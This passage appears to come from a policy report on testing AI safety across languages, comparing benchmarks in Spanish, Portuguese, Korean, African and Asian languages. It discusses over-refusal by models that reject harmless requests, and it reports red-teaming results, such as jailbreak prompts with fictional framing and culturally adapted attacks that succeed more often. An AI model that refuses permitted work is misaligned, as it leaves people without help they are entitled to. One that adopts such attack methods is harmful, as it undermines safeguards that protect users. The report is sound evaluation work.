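A government cannot simply translate the existing tests. The Forum says test writers and graders need both native fluency and subject expertise, and few people have both. Export controls can restrict who may see the prompts, and every translator or translation service that handles them adds to the risk of a leak. Translation also doesn't solve contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, because a model trained on the English questions may recognise the Spanish ones.

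Since nobody can test all 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum proposes three levels of coverage: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It would choose priority languages by criteria such as number of speakers, presence of likely attackers and variety of scripts. The Forum does not assign any language to a level, but Spanish and Portuguese would probably qualify for full testing on number of speakers alone. For jailbreaks, it recommends covering more languages because an attacker can choose one that few customers use.

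The number of speakers does not always seem to determine which languages a benchmark covers. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that the Forum mentions, tests 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese. Its planned additions are Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but not Spanish or Portuguese.

### What developers disclose

The Forum advises developers to report results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack. It also advises them to show how much raters disagreed, but it publishes no such results from its own members.

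Yong and colleagues use results from XSafety, a test in ten languages, to show that averages can hide serious failures. The table shows the percentage of responses judged harmless for four models from 2022 and 2023.

| Model | English | Spanish | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
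| Vicuna | 94.0 | 88.8 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

Vicuna had the second-best score in both English and Spanish, but more than 80% of its responses in Bengali were harmful. ChatGPT had the best average across languages, while PaLM 2 did better in its weakest language than the other models did in theirs.

The choice of languages can change the ranking too. Llama 2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali, so its average covers only eight languages. On those eight, Vicuna's average rises to 78.9 and overtakes Llama 2's. A developer can therefore raise its model's average by leaving out the languages in which the model does worst.

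Developers usually describe their own tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A summary like this can be accurate overall but wrong for one language, so a regulator should ask for the underlying figures in the local language. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its own app made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did over a direct connection without them. The Peruvian bank from the earlier example builds its own app, so it could not assume that its customers would get the better result.

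Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Since existing tests in these fields are mostly in English, a regulator in Latin America should ask how well these safeguards work in Spanish and Portuguese.

### The New Delhi commitments

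In February 2026, AI developers signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the commitments as containing a clear but nonbinding requirement to evaluate models in multiple languages. The Frontier Model Forum describes them more cautiously, as recognising the need for better multilingual abilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultures. A developer that ran no multilingual tests would fail to meet the requirement in the first account but could still claim to recognise the need described in the second. Neither account mentions a minimum number of languages, a deadline or a duty to publish results.

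The Forum's brief, published five months later, gives little sign that the promised work was done. It describes multilingual coverage as still limited and offers recommendations but no results. Individual developers may have done more than their industry body reports.

Bhatia and colleagues, who work at civil-society organisations and universities in the United States, Europe and India, worry that developers could meet the commitments with superficial tests. They give the example of a health test translated from English into an Indian language, which might contain few questions about tuberculosis, a disease that is common in India and much rarer in the West. A developer could report a good score on this test and keep its promise without learning how the model answers a common health question. The group wants developers to publish detailed results regularly and allow independent testing. It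 considers existing programmes for outside researchers insufficient because they let companies choose their own evaluators.

### Whether the shortage matters if safety transfers

A shortage of tests would matter less if English results reliably held in other languages, and there is some evidence that they increasingly do. The two closed models that Atil and colleagues tested handled plain harmful requests well in all ten languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which safety training in a carefully chosen subset of languages also worked in many others. They also report that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English before checking it detects toxic language better than a multilingual filter does. A developer could use this method to protect users in a language that has almost no safety data.

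A language with few tests may still be well served, because one carefully built test may be more useful than several poor translations. Mustafa and Wu describe a competition to detect hate speech in four languages, in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (0.85 against 0.81). The organisers partly credit the quality of the Bodo data, on which human raters agreed far more often.

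Counts of tests and papers show where researchers have checked for safety, but not whether it transfers between languages. Most of the evidence for transfer comes from models refusing translated English prompts in widely used languages. If a model were found safe in 20 languages picked at random, it could still be unsafe in up to 14% of all languages, at 95% confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Real tests provide less assurance because researchers tend to choose languages with plenty of text, where models usually do better.

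Excessive caution may also explain some apparent transfer. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which Claude was less vulnerable to harmful prompts in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to object to harmless ones. Counting only unsafe responses would have made Claude's safeguards appear to transfer very well.

Transfer can also fail after a developer releases a model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which training a model on a new language weakened its safeguards, even though the training material was harmless. A company that adapted an imported model to Guarani could therefore make it less safe without knowing it, and would need a test in Guarani to find out.

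## Safety tests written for a particular country or region

Even a test in good Spanish can miss a harm that depends on one country's laws. Suppose that on the Wednesday before a Sunday election, the editor of a news site asks a chatbot to write a headline about an opinion poll that finished that morning. In the United States this is ordinary journalism, and a refusal would be an over-refusal. It is also legal in Mexico, which bans publishing polls only in the last three days before the vote. Spain bans it in the last five days, so the editor would break the law by publishing the headline, and a good response would include a warning.

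An English test would class the request as harmless, and a Spanish translation of that test would count a headline without a warning as a correct answer in Madrid. To score the response properly, the tester has to know the country, its election law and the date of the vote. People who write a test for one country can build that knowledge into the prompts and the scoring.

### Ten countries and three measures

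*XL-SafetyBench*, which Choi and colleagues published in May 2026, has 5,500 test cases for ten country-language pairs. The countries are the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Spain is the only Spanish-speaking country among them, and none is in Latin America or Africa.

Each country has 450 attack prompts and 100 everyday scenarios. The attacks cover 50 types of harm, 25 shared by all countries and 25 specific to the country. One of the Korean types is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. Language models with web search proposed the local harms and wrote the prompts, and two native speakers per country chose the best ones. In the scenarios, the user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions a cultural mistake in passing. In one Turkish scenario,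 the user plans to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

Besides the attack success rate, the team reports two others:

- The neutral-safe rate is the share of attack prompts that draw an irrelevant or incoherent reply.
- The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of scenarios in which the model points out the mistake, leaving out replies that do not address the scenario at all.

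The table shows the attack success and cultural sensitivity rates, in percent, for six of the ten leading models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Attack success, US | Attack success, Spain | Cultural sensitivity, US | Cultural sensitivity, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 87 | 71 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 48.2 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 7.1 | 19.6 | 84 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 45.8 | 90 | 73 |
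| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 85 | 57 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 32 | 13 |
| All ten models | 34.5 | 48.3 | 69.5 | 47.2 |

On the American prompts, Grok 4.20 looks almost as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the Spanish prompts, attacks on Grok succeeded about as often as attacks on GPT-5.4. The Spanish set may be harder, because the two sets contain different prompts and the team kept only attacks that had already worked on at least one of three other models. But harder prompts alone are unlikely to explain Grok's result, since its attack success rate was 45 points higher on the Spanish set than on the American one, compared with 14 points for the average model.

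The lower cultural scores for Spain probably do not come from the models' poor Spanish. When the team changed the language of the scenarios, models noticed more mistakes in European languages than in English. The models also seem to know many of the rules they fail to apply. On average, the ten models recognised a mistake 83.2% of the time when a short message contained little else, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer task.

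The team concludes that models that resist attacks are not always culturally aware. Across the ten models, those with lower attack success rates did tend to notice more mistakes (r = −0.74, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Most of this correlation comes from the three open models, and among the seven closed models r was −0.27. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.6, which is too wide to show that the two abilities are unrelated. Results for individual models are better evidence for the team's conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the highest average cultural score, 76.1%, but attacks on it succeeded 43.4% of the time.

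The team also tested 27 models built for particular countries, including Spain's ALIA 40B. Most of them detected fewer than 15% of the mistakes, even though the scenarios came from their own countries. Local models with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant replies (r = −0.81). This correlation is partly arithmetic, because a response cannot be both unsafe and irrelevant. But four of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35% gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. A ministry that chose a national model for its low attack success rate could therefore end up with one that does not understand the questions.

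### Changing the language and the setting separately

*XL-SafetyBench* changes the language and the country together, so it cannot separate their effects. *ROK-FORTRESS*, by Lee and colleagues, separates them for English and Korean. The team, from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, used 1,235 tasks on national security and public safety. Of these, 670 mention particular places, people or institutions. Korean translators and experts produced four versions of each, one for every combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean).

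Each response gets a harm score from 0 to 100, based on up to seven yes-or-no questions weighted by how dangerous the information is. A refusal scores 0. Invented average scores show what the design can measure.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 35 |
| Korean | 30 | 29 |

Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the American setting but by only 6 in the Korean setting. Switching to a Korean setting lowers it by 5 points in English and 1 in Korean, or 3 on average. Making both changes lowers it by 11 points, not the 15 expected from adding the 10 and the 5. A translated test covers only the American setting, so a tester using it alone would see the 10-point drop but could not predict the score in Korean with a Korean setting.

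Across the 14 models in the real study, switching to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, measured on the 565 tasks without local references. Switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. For most models, making both changes lowered the score by roughly the sum of the two effects. After a correction for testing 14 models, only two models, both Korean, showed a clear interaction like the one in the example: K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0 points).

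Models therefore responded more safely to Korean prompts on average, but some of this was excessive caution. They also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. Without the jailbreak wording, open models' compliance with harmful requests was 6 points higher in Korean.

A second Korean project found that a local setting had the opposite effect. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that separates what a prompt asks for from its cultural content. In a harmless example, the method would turn "Write a complaint about the late trains in Chicago" into "Write a complaint about [service] in [place]" and then fill the gaps from local news, laws and online discussions. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) used this method to compare 500 translated prompts with 500 adapted ones in each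 of four languages, on four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters.

| Language | Attack success, translated (%) | Attack success, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1 | 38.2 |
| Japanese | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| Thai | 36.0 | 47.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6 | 60.1 |

The adapted prompts succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of model and language, by 9.3 points on average. This is the most direct evidence that translated tests miss local risks, though culture may not explain the whole difference. An automated judge scored how well each prompt targeted the intended harm. For toxic language in Japanese, the translated prompts scored 0.56 out of 5 and the adapted ones 4.25. Many of the translations apparently no longer asked for anything toxic, which a competent translator could have fixed without adapting the prompts to Japanese culture. In Korean, where the translated prompts were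 much better (4.17 against 4.62 for the adapted ones, across all harms), adaptation still raised the success rate by 9.1 points.

The two projects reached different conclusions about Korean partly because they localised their tests differently. Lee's team kept each attack the same except for replacing American names with Korean equivalents. The attacks had been tuned against American models, and changing the details may have weakened them. Choi, Lim and Kim took new details from Korean news and law, and they tested smaller models on a wider range of harms. A regulator who only replaces the FBI with the local police in an English test should not expect the same results as from a test built from local cases.

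### Latin America: bias in local sayings

The results for Spain in *XL-SafetyBench* are a poor substitute for tests written for Latin America. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested cultural knowledge, and every model did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America.

The most developed Latin American test in Spanish measures bias. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, wrote 4,156 prompts around sayings and stereotypes about gender, race, class and migrants. Most of the team works at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. About 60% of the prompts are new, and the rest adapt BBQ, the English bias test that the Barcelona team also used. As in BBQ, the right answer is "unknown" when the text gives too little information. The team scores the answers with this formula:

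*bias score = ±√[(1 − accuracy)² + lean²]*

The lean is the share of answers that wrongly disfavour the marginalised group, minus the share that wrongly disfavour the other group. A positive lean means that more of the errors hurt the marginalised group. On questions that appear in both languages and don't give enough information to answer, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.449 and a lean of 0.158 in Spanish. Together these gave a bias score of 0.573, compared with 0.369 in English. Low accuracy accounts for most of both scores. A model that guessed at random would also get a high bias score, so a regulator should ask for the accuracy and the lean separately.

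The team concludes that measures against bias in English do not transfer well to Spanish. The results on its matched questions only partly support this. When the text did not contain enough information to answer, four of the six models scored worse in Spanish and two scored better. When the text did contain the answer, all six scored better in Spanish.

The strongest result comes from the questions about migrants, many of which reflect hostility towards Venezuelans in neighbouring countries. The team based these questions on 35 recurring claims from Latin American social media. On questions that didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4o mini scored 0.05 for racism and 0.51 for xenophobia, and all six models did worst on xenophobia. An English test would not have shown this, because BBQ's questions about nationality reflect American stereotypes and the team couldn't use any of them.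 For the same reason, the migrant questions have no English version, so nobody can use them to tell whether the models are more biased in Spanish than in English.

*SESGO* treats Latin America largely as one region, with some details taken from Colombia. A newer collection could help people in other countries write their own versions of it. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, by Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, describes 4,789 associations between groups and stereotypes, gathered from 83 participants and covering 15 countries.

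Robles and colleagues presented *SESGO* at AIES, a conference on AI ethics, and the prompts and code are on GitHub. But all six models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and the paper includes no plan to test newer ones. A regulator could use the prompts today but would have to run them on newer models itself.

### Latin America: attacks in Spanish and Portuguese

*LatAm-RT* is a red-teaming test in Latin American Spanish with 284 prompts in four areas of risk, including fraud and political harm. It has three levels of localisation, from least to most culturally specific. Researchers can use these levels to study how much local detail a test needs, which a simple comparison of translated and local prompts cannot show. If attack success rose from the first level to the second but not from the second to the third, a regulator could save money by leaving out the most detailed prompts.

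The test may be too small to answer that question. If the prompts were divided evenly, each level would have about 95, and a measured rate of 25% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 35%. Each area of risk would have only 24 prompts per level, so the same measured rate could mean anything from 12% to 45%. The dataset is public, but it appears to have no accompanying paper or published results.

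Brazil's main contribution, MiJaBench, is far larger, with 25,981 jailbreak prompts in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) at the Federal University of Goiás introduced it in *Safety Is Not Universal* and used it to test whether models protect all minorities equally. Each prompt combines a hateful statement about one of 16 groups with a fictional setting and one of four jailbreak techniques. The team ran all the prompts on 14 models and reported a defence rate, the share of attacks that fail.

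Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups. Across the models, attacks aimed at Black people failed more often than average, by 12.3 points in English and 4.9 in Portuguese, while attacks aimed at people with disabilities failed less often, by 8.1 and 4.1 points. The seven groups tested in both languages rank in nearly the same order, so English results are a good guide to which groups a model will protect least in Portuguese. They are a poorer guide to the size of the gaps, which were less than half as wide in Portuguese. These figures do not show whether the models were safer overall in one language, because each is a difference from that language's average.

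The Portuguese prompts are only partly local. The team did not translate them from English, but it took the hateful statements from a synthetic Portuguese collection and had Qwen3, a Chinese model, write the final prompts. The English statements came from a different source, which weakens the comparison between languages. The reviewers did find that 97% of a sample of 864 Portuguese prompts targeted the right group.

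MiJaBench also has no harmless prompts. Its most surprising result is that Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters defended against 36% of attacks, whether counted in English alone or in both languages combined, while Qwen3 with 32 billion defended against 16%. The small model may have better safeguards, or it may refuse or misunderstand more requests of every kind. A few hundred harmless prompts about the same groups would help settle the question. The team has released its prompts, responses and scripts. Newer versions have replaced the most capable closed models it tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

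### African tests built from successful attacks

The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, supported by the mobile phone operators' industry association GSMA, asked the public to attack models in African languages. 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers removed duplicates and invalid entries, had several language models score each attack, and kept only attacks that worked again when repeated. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 4,216 attacks remain in the final test.

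The result is a large collection of real failures, but it cannot measure how often models fail. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot one attack and 100 of the attacks work. A test made from those 100 would give the same chatbot an attack success rate of 100%, although the original rate was 10%. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether known problems persist in a newer model.

Its coverage of languages is also uneven. Swahili makes up 33.4% of the cases, Hausa 21.6% and Yoruba 14.1%, while Akan makes up only 3.2%, or about 135 cases. Akan may have attracted fewer participants, or the models that scored the entries may have failed to detect successful attacks in Akan.

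*TukaBench* instead starts from a fixed list of prompts, with 986 for each of seven African languages, divided into several sets. One set is a translation of an English test that keeps its Western details. Another is the same test adapted to African settings before translation, so that a question about cheating in exams names a Ugandan exam. A third consists of 343 new prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then translated and adapted. A mixed-language version of the third set covers six of the languages.

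Models refused the adapted prompts least often, which suggests that local detail matters as well as language. But the adapted prompts contain more detail than the originals, and the team acknowledges that the two are not directly equivalent. The team also removed new prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the set of new prompts is harder by design.

The models' averages differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful responses rose from 13.9% in English to 32.6% in the African languages, while Grok 4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate stayed at about 2%, but the share of its responses that neither complied nor refused doubled, from 21.9% to 44.0%. Attack success rates alone would make Gemini's safeguards appear to transfer almost perfectly.

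### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, asked people to judge comprehension directly. The team wrote or adapted 400 openly harmful English prompts, most about situations specific to Nigeria, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language rated a sample of responses from six models, about 120 per model in each language. The table shows the results in percent.

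| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Yoruba | Attack success, Pidgin | Prompts understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 12 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 23 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 46 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 28 |

Qwen3 had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the prompts. Gemini's low rate is more reassuring, because it understood 92% of the prompts and refused 55%. GPT-4o mini shows the clearest failure of transfer, refusing 47% of the prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba. Its attack success rate was more than twice as high in Yoruba as in English.

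The team states that attacks succeeded more often against most models in the Nigerian languages. This is true for Pidgin, where the success rate rose for four of the six models, but not for Yoruba, where it rose for only two. Each figure is based on about 120 responses, so GPT-4o mini's rise from 18% to 23% in Pidgin could be due to chance, unlike its rise to 41% in Yoruba.

The comprehension ratings may also be unreliable. Raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood only 50% of the English prompts, a lower share than in Yoruba. Since the model also refused 47% of the English prompts, the raters may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. Asking each model harmless questions in the same language would measure comprehension separately from refusal. The team plans to release its prompts but has not yet done so, which prevents other researchers from checking the ratings.

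### Local validity and comparability

Results from a test that closely fits one country are hard to compare with results from other tests. The xenophobia questions in *SESGO* come from Latin American debates, which makes them valuable but also explains why they have no English version. If a Colombian regulator finds that a model fails 30% of a purely local test, it knows that the model has a problem in Colombia, but not whether the developer neglected Spanish or whether the model would fail as often on equally difficult questions in English.

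A test can offer some comparability with English and some coverage of local harms if it has two parts. The first part contains prompts in both English and the local language, and native speakers check the translations. A regulator can use it to compare the model with the developer's English results. The second part covers local harms that have no English equivalent, so its results can't be compared in this way. *SESGO* already has this structure, with adapted questions that match English ones and new questions that do not. Combining the two parts into one score would obscure both the comparison with English and the results on local harms.

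A safety test written locally may still not measure safety. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,717 prompts that native speakers wrote in Kazakh in the style of children and teenagers. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of a sample of 1,001, which the team presents as evidence of safety gaps. But the published examples include a question a model should answer, about whether it is normal to feel dizzy when standing up. A low refusal rate on such prompts may be a good result. Someone has to mark which prompts call for a refusal before the 28.2% can be interpreted.

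Small samples limit how precisely a local test can measure any one harm. *XL-SafetyBench* has five scenarios for each cultural mistake, so one changed response moves the rate for that mistake by 20 percentage points. Larger tests cost more, and Choi, Lim and Kim report that each new culture needs expensive expert review. They also warn that a fixed collection of news and laws goes out of date. If Spain shortened its ban on opinion polls, the correct answer to the editor's request would change.

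Few people write these tests, so their choices are influential. Two of the three people behind the comparison in four Asian languages also helped develop the method it uses. Writers in Nigeria drafted all the new prompts in *TukaBench*, although the test also covers languages of East and southern Africa. Local translators changed names and places, but a harm that those writers didn't think of would probably still be missing from the Kiswahili version. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking consumer agencies, election authorities and others who handle local complaints to suggest cases before the test writers begin.

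Someone also has to keep running the tests after the researchers move on. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes a shared site called LatamBoard, where people could publish Latin American tests under open licences and run them on new models using a common procedure. This would help update old results such as those for *SESGO*. But it would also make the prompts easier to find for anyone collecting training data.

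A model trained on a test's prompts may pass it without being safer in general. MiJaBench is intended partly for training. Brito and colleagues trained a small Llama model on part of their own data and raised its defence rate for attacks on Native Americans, a group they had left out of the training, from 32% to 73%. Such training is useful, but the same prompts can no longer be used to test the model independently. A regulator could publish some of its prompts and keep a second set, written by the same people in the same way, on its own computers. A model that did much better on the published set than on the private one would probably have been trained on the published prompts.

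## How translation and automated scoring distort results

Most comparisons so far have used prompts translated from English and an automated judge to score the responses. Even if the original prompts are good, errors in translation or scoring can create a false gap between the published rates for two languages or hide a real one.

### How a request changes in translation

A literal translation can make a harmful request harmless or milder, or make a harmless one harmful, as three invented Spanish examples show. A question about selling "hot" (stolen) phones can become one about selling phones that overheat. A verb meaning "to con" can become one meaning "to persuade", which gives the model less reason to refuse. A photographer's question about how to shoot a wedding can become one about firing at the guests. A model would be right to refuse this last version, but a tester using the labels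 for the English prompts would record an over-refusal.

*How I Aligned Your Model* warns that a test with unnatural-sounding prompts measures translation quality rather than safety. *IndicSafe* instructed translators to preserve intent, tone and harm instead of translating word for word, and to flag untranslatable phrases rather than soften them.

Some translation errors get through anyway. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check translations of 296 harmful requests into four lower-resource languages. Depending on the language, 93.6% to 100% of the translations kept their harmful intent. In the language with the lowest rate, about 19 requests had lost some or all of that intent, enough to change the measured unsafe rate by up to six percentage points. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific gap in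 Koyejo's data, but a few bad translations can distort a small test.

How much translation distorts a test also depends on the type of harm. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that some harms survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. They call translated tests a necessary but insufficient first step.

### Seven English tests in eleven languages

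In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) kept an unusually full record of what went wrong when they translated seven English collections into eleven languages, including Spanish. Four of the collections contain safety prompts, one contains real chatbot conversations and two contain mathematics problems.

"Reasoning-guided" means a stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, proposed three sets of translation instructions and helped the team choose among them. The team tried each set with five cheaper models on 70 Thai items. It chose GPT-5-mini, which produced 68 correctly structured translations and would cost about $97 for the whole collection. GPT-5.1 produced 70 but would cost about $145.

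In the two collections with detailed records, 978 of 6,820 translations (about 14%) failed at first. A first round of repairs recovered 392, and later rounds recovered all but four of the rest, bringing coverage to 99.94%. Failures in the trial included broken formatting, missing messages and apparent refusals to translate. Refusals are the most worrying for a safety test, because dropping those prompts would probably make the test milder than the English one.

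Translations can be wrong even when coverage is high. Across all seven collections, 274 translations (1.2%) were still in English. Most were in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, where they made up 3.6% of the translations. A tester who missed them would have reported English results as results in another language.

The team then used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to check the meaning in two ways. When they gave it each translation beside its English source, it rated 99.6% as preserving the intent or the mathematical content. When they gave it each safety prompt alone, it labelled 6.7% of the prompts it had called harmful in English as harmless after translation (5.6% for Spanish). The estimate of how often translation changed a prompt's intent therefore depends on how the model was used to check it.

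The higher figure probably overstates the damage. Gemma's labels matched the original ones for only 88.7% of the English prompts and 88.4% of the Spanish ones. Because its accuracy barely fell in Spanish, many of the changed labels may reflect its own inconsistency on borderline prompts. The lower figure may understate the damage, since models tend to rate translations too highly.

Bilingual reviewers could determine whether the translations are correct, but the team has no verified human results yet. It plans to have people check 15 items per language. Even if all 15 Spanish items were translated correctly, the error rate across the full Spanish set could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

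The team also ran two small models on the translated prompts. Qwen2.5 7B refused 6.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts in English and 15.8% in Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. A single combined score would not have shown that Qwen refused too often in Spanish and Llama not often enough in Turkish.

The team also limited each safety response to 768 tokens, which cut off more responses in other languages than in English, sometimes before any harmful detail appeared. The increases in harmfulness outside English are therefore more convincing than the decreases.

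### The same answer judged in several languages

A language model used as a judge should give the same verdict on the same answer in any language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) reports a test of this with five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The models judged matching answers to five kinds of task, in 25 languages altogether. Every answer was correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them.

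The study measured consistency with kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The average kappa was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ between languages, if a judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict. On reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which imply that it gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. On mathematics, Aya Expanse had a higher kappa, 0.19, but it accepted 56% of the answers, which implies that it gave the same verdict only about 60% of the time. Readers need both kappa and the raw agreement to tell these cases apart.

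Model judges were more consistent with English in European languages such as Spanish and German than in low-resource ones. Consistency also varied with the task, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict made it more consistent, and yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades from 1 to 5. A majority vote of three open models was usually more consistent than the least consistent of the three, but it was more consistent than the best one in only two of ten comparisons. Voting is therefore mainly useful when a tester does not know which judge is most consistent.

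None of the tasks concerned safety. The test also contained no wrong answers, so Fu and Liu could not measure how often a judge accepts an answer it should reject. In a safety test, that error would mean missing an unsafe response.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for Canada's AI safety institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested safety judgements directly. They collected GPT-4o mini's responses to 56 prompts about violence and other overt harms, and to 300 prompts asking for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as hiring. They translated the prompts and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and gave them to six judges to assess for safety.

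For the overt harms, each judge was highly consistent across languages in identifying refusals. The judges agreed much less about whether the advice and decisions were safe. In English, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, which was no better than chance because most judges rated nearly every response safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe, on the grounds that models should not give such advice. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them.

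No person labelled these responses, so the study cannot show which judge was right. It does suggest that an automated count of refusals is stronger evidence than an automated count of unsafe financial advice.

Automated judges can also work well outside English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a jailbreak test in Indian languages, compared its judge's decisions on whether responses were safe with those of human raters. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. The raters followed the same written guidelines as the judge, which probably raised their agreement.

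How a study counts invalid responses can change the unsafe rate more than its choice of judge does. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of Llama 3 8B's responses to MultiJail. In Swahili, GPT-4o labelled 129 responses unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if the total includes invalid responses and 59% if it does not. Claude's labels give similar rates of 42% and 55%. In English, GPT-4o labelled no responses invalid, so its unsafe rate is about 3% either way.

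### When people need to score the responses

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Fifteen papers relied on a single family of judges.

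Only four of the 33 papers concerned safety or toxicity. Three of these had no check of the judge, and all three included Spanish. No paper covered an Indigenous language of the Americas, so the survey offers no evidence that any judge works in Guarani or Quechua.

The survey recommends checking the judge in every language it scores and, for low-resource languages, having people evaluate at least a sample, as several governments did in their joint test. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites research in which judges rated responses in lower-resource languages more leniently, so an unchecked judge may make a model look safest in the languages where its safeguards are weakest.

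Evaluations also need human judges when a response depends on local culture or on specialist knowledge, such as medicine or law. A model that handles Spanish well may still misjudge an answer about Peruvian banking rules. Models also tend to overrate their own text, and in a language that few models work well in, the same model may end up both answering and judging.

Human raters make mistakes and disagree, and a speaker of one dialect may misjudge text in another. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report how they chose their raters, which languages the raters speak and what expertise the raters have.

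### Sample size: an invented example

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 harmful prompts in English and the same 300 in Spanish. The model gives 36 unsafe responses in English (12%) and 54 in Spanish (18%). If these were two independent samples, the 95% interval for the 6-point gap would run from roughly 0.3 to 11.7 points, so the Spanish rate could be barely higher than the English one or almost twice as high.

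However, each Spanish prompt has an English counterpart, so the samples are not independent. The comparison depends on how many prompts drew an unsafe response in only one language. The table shows two ways to reach the same totals of 36 and 54.

| Unsafe in both | Unsafe only in English | Unsafe only in Spanish | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 24 | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| 6 | 30 | 48 | 0.3 to 11.7 |

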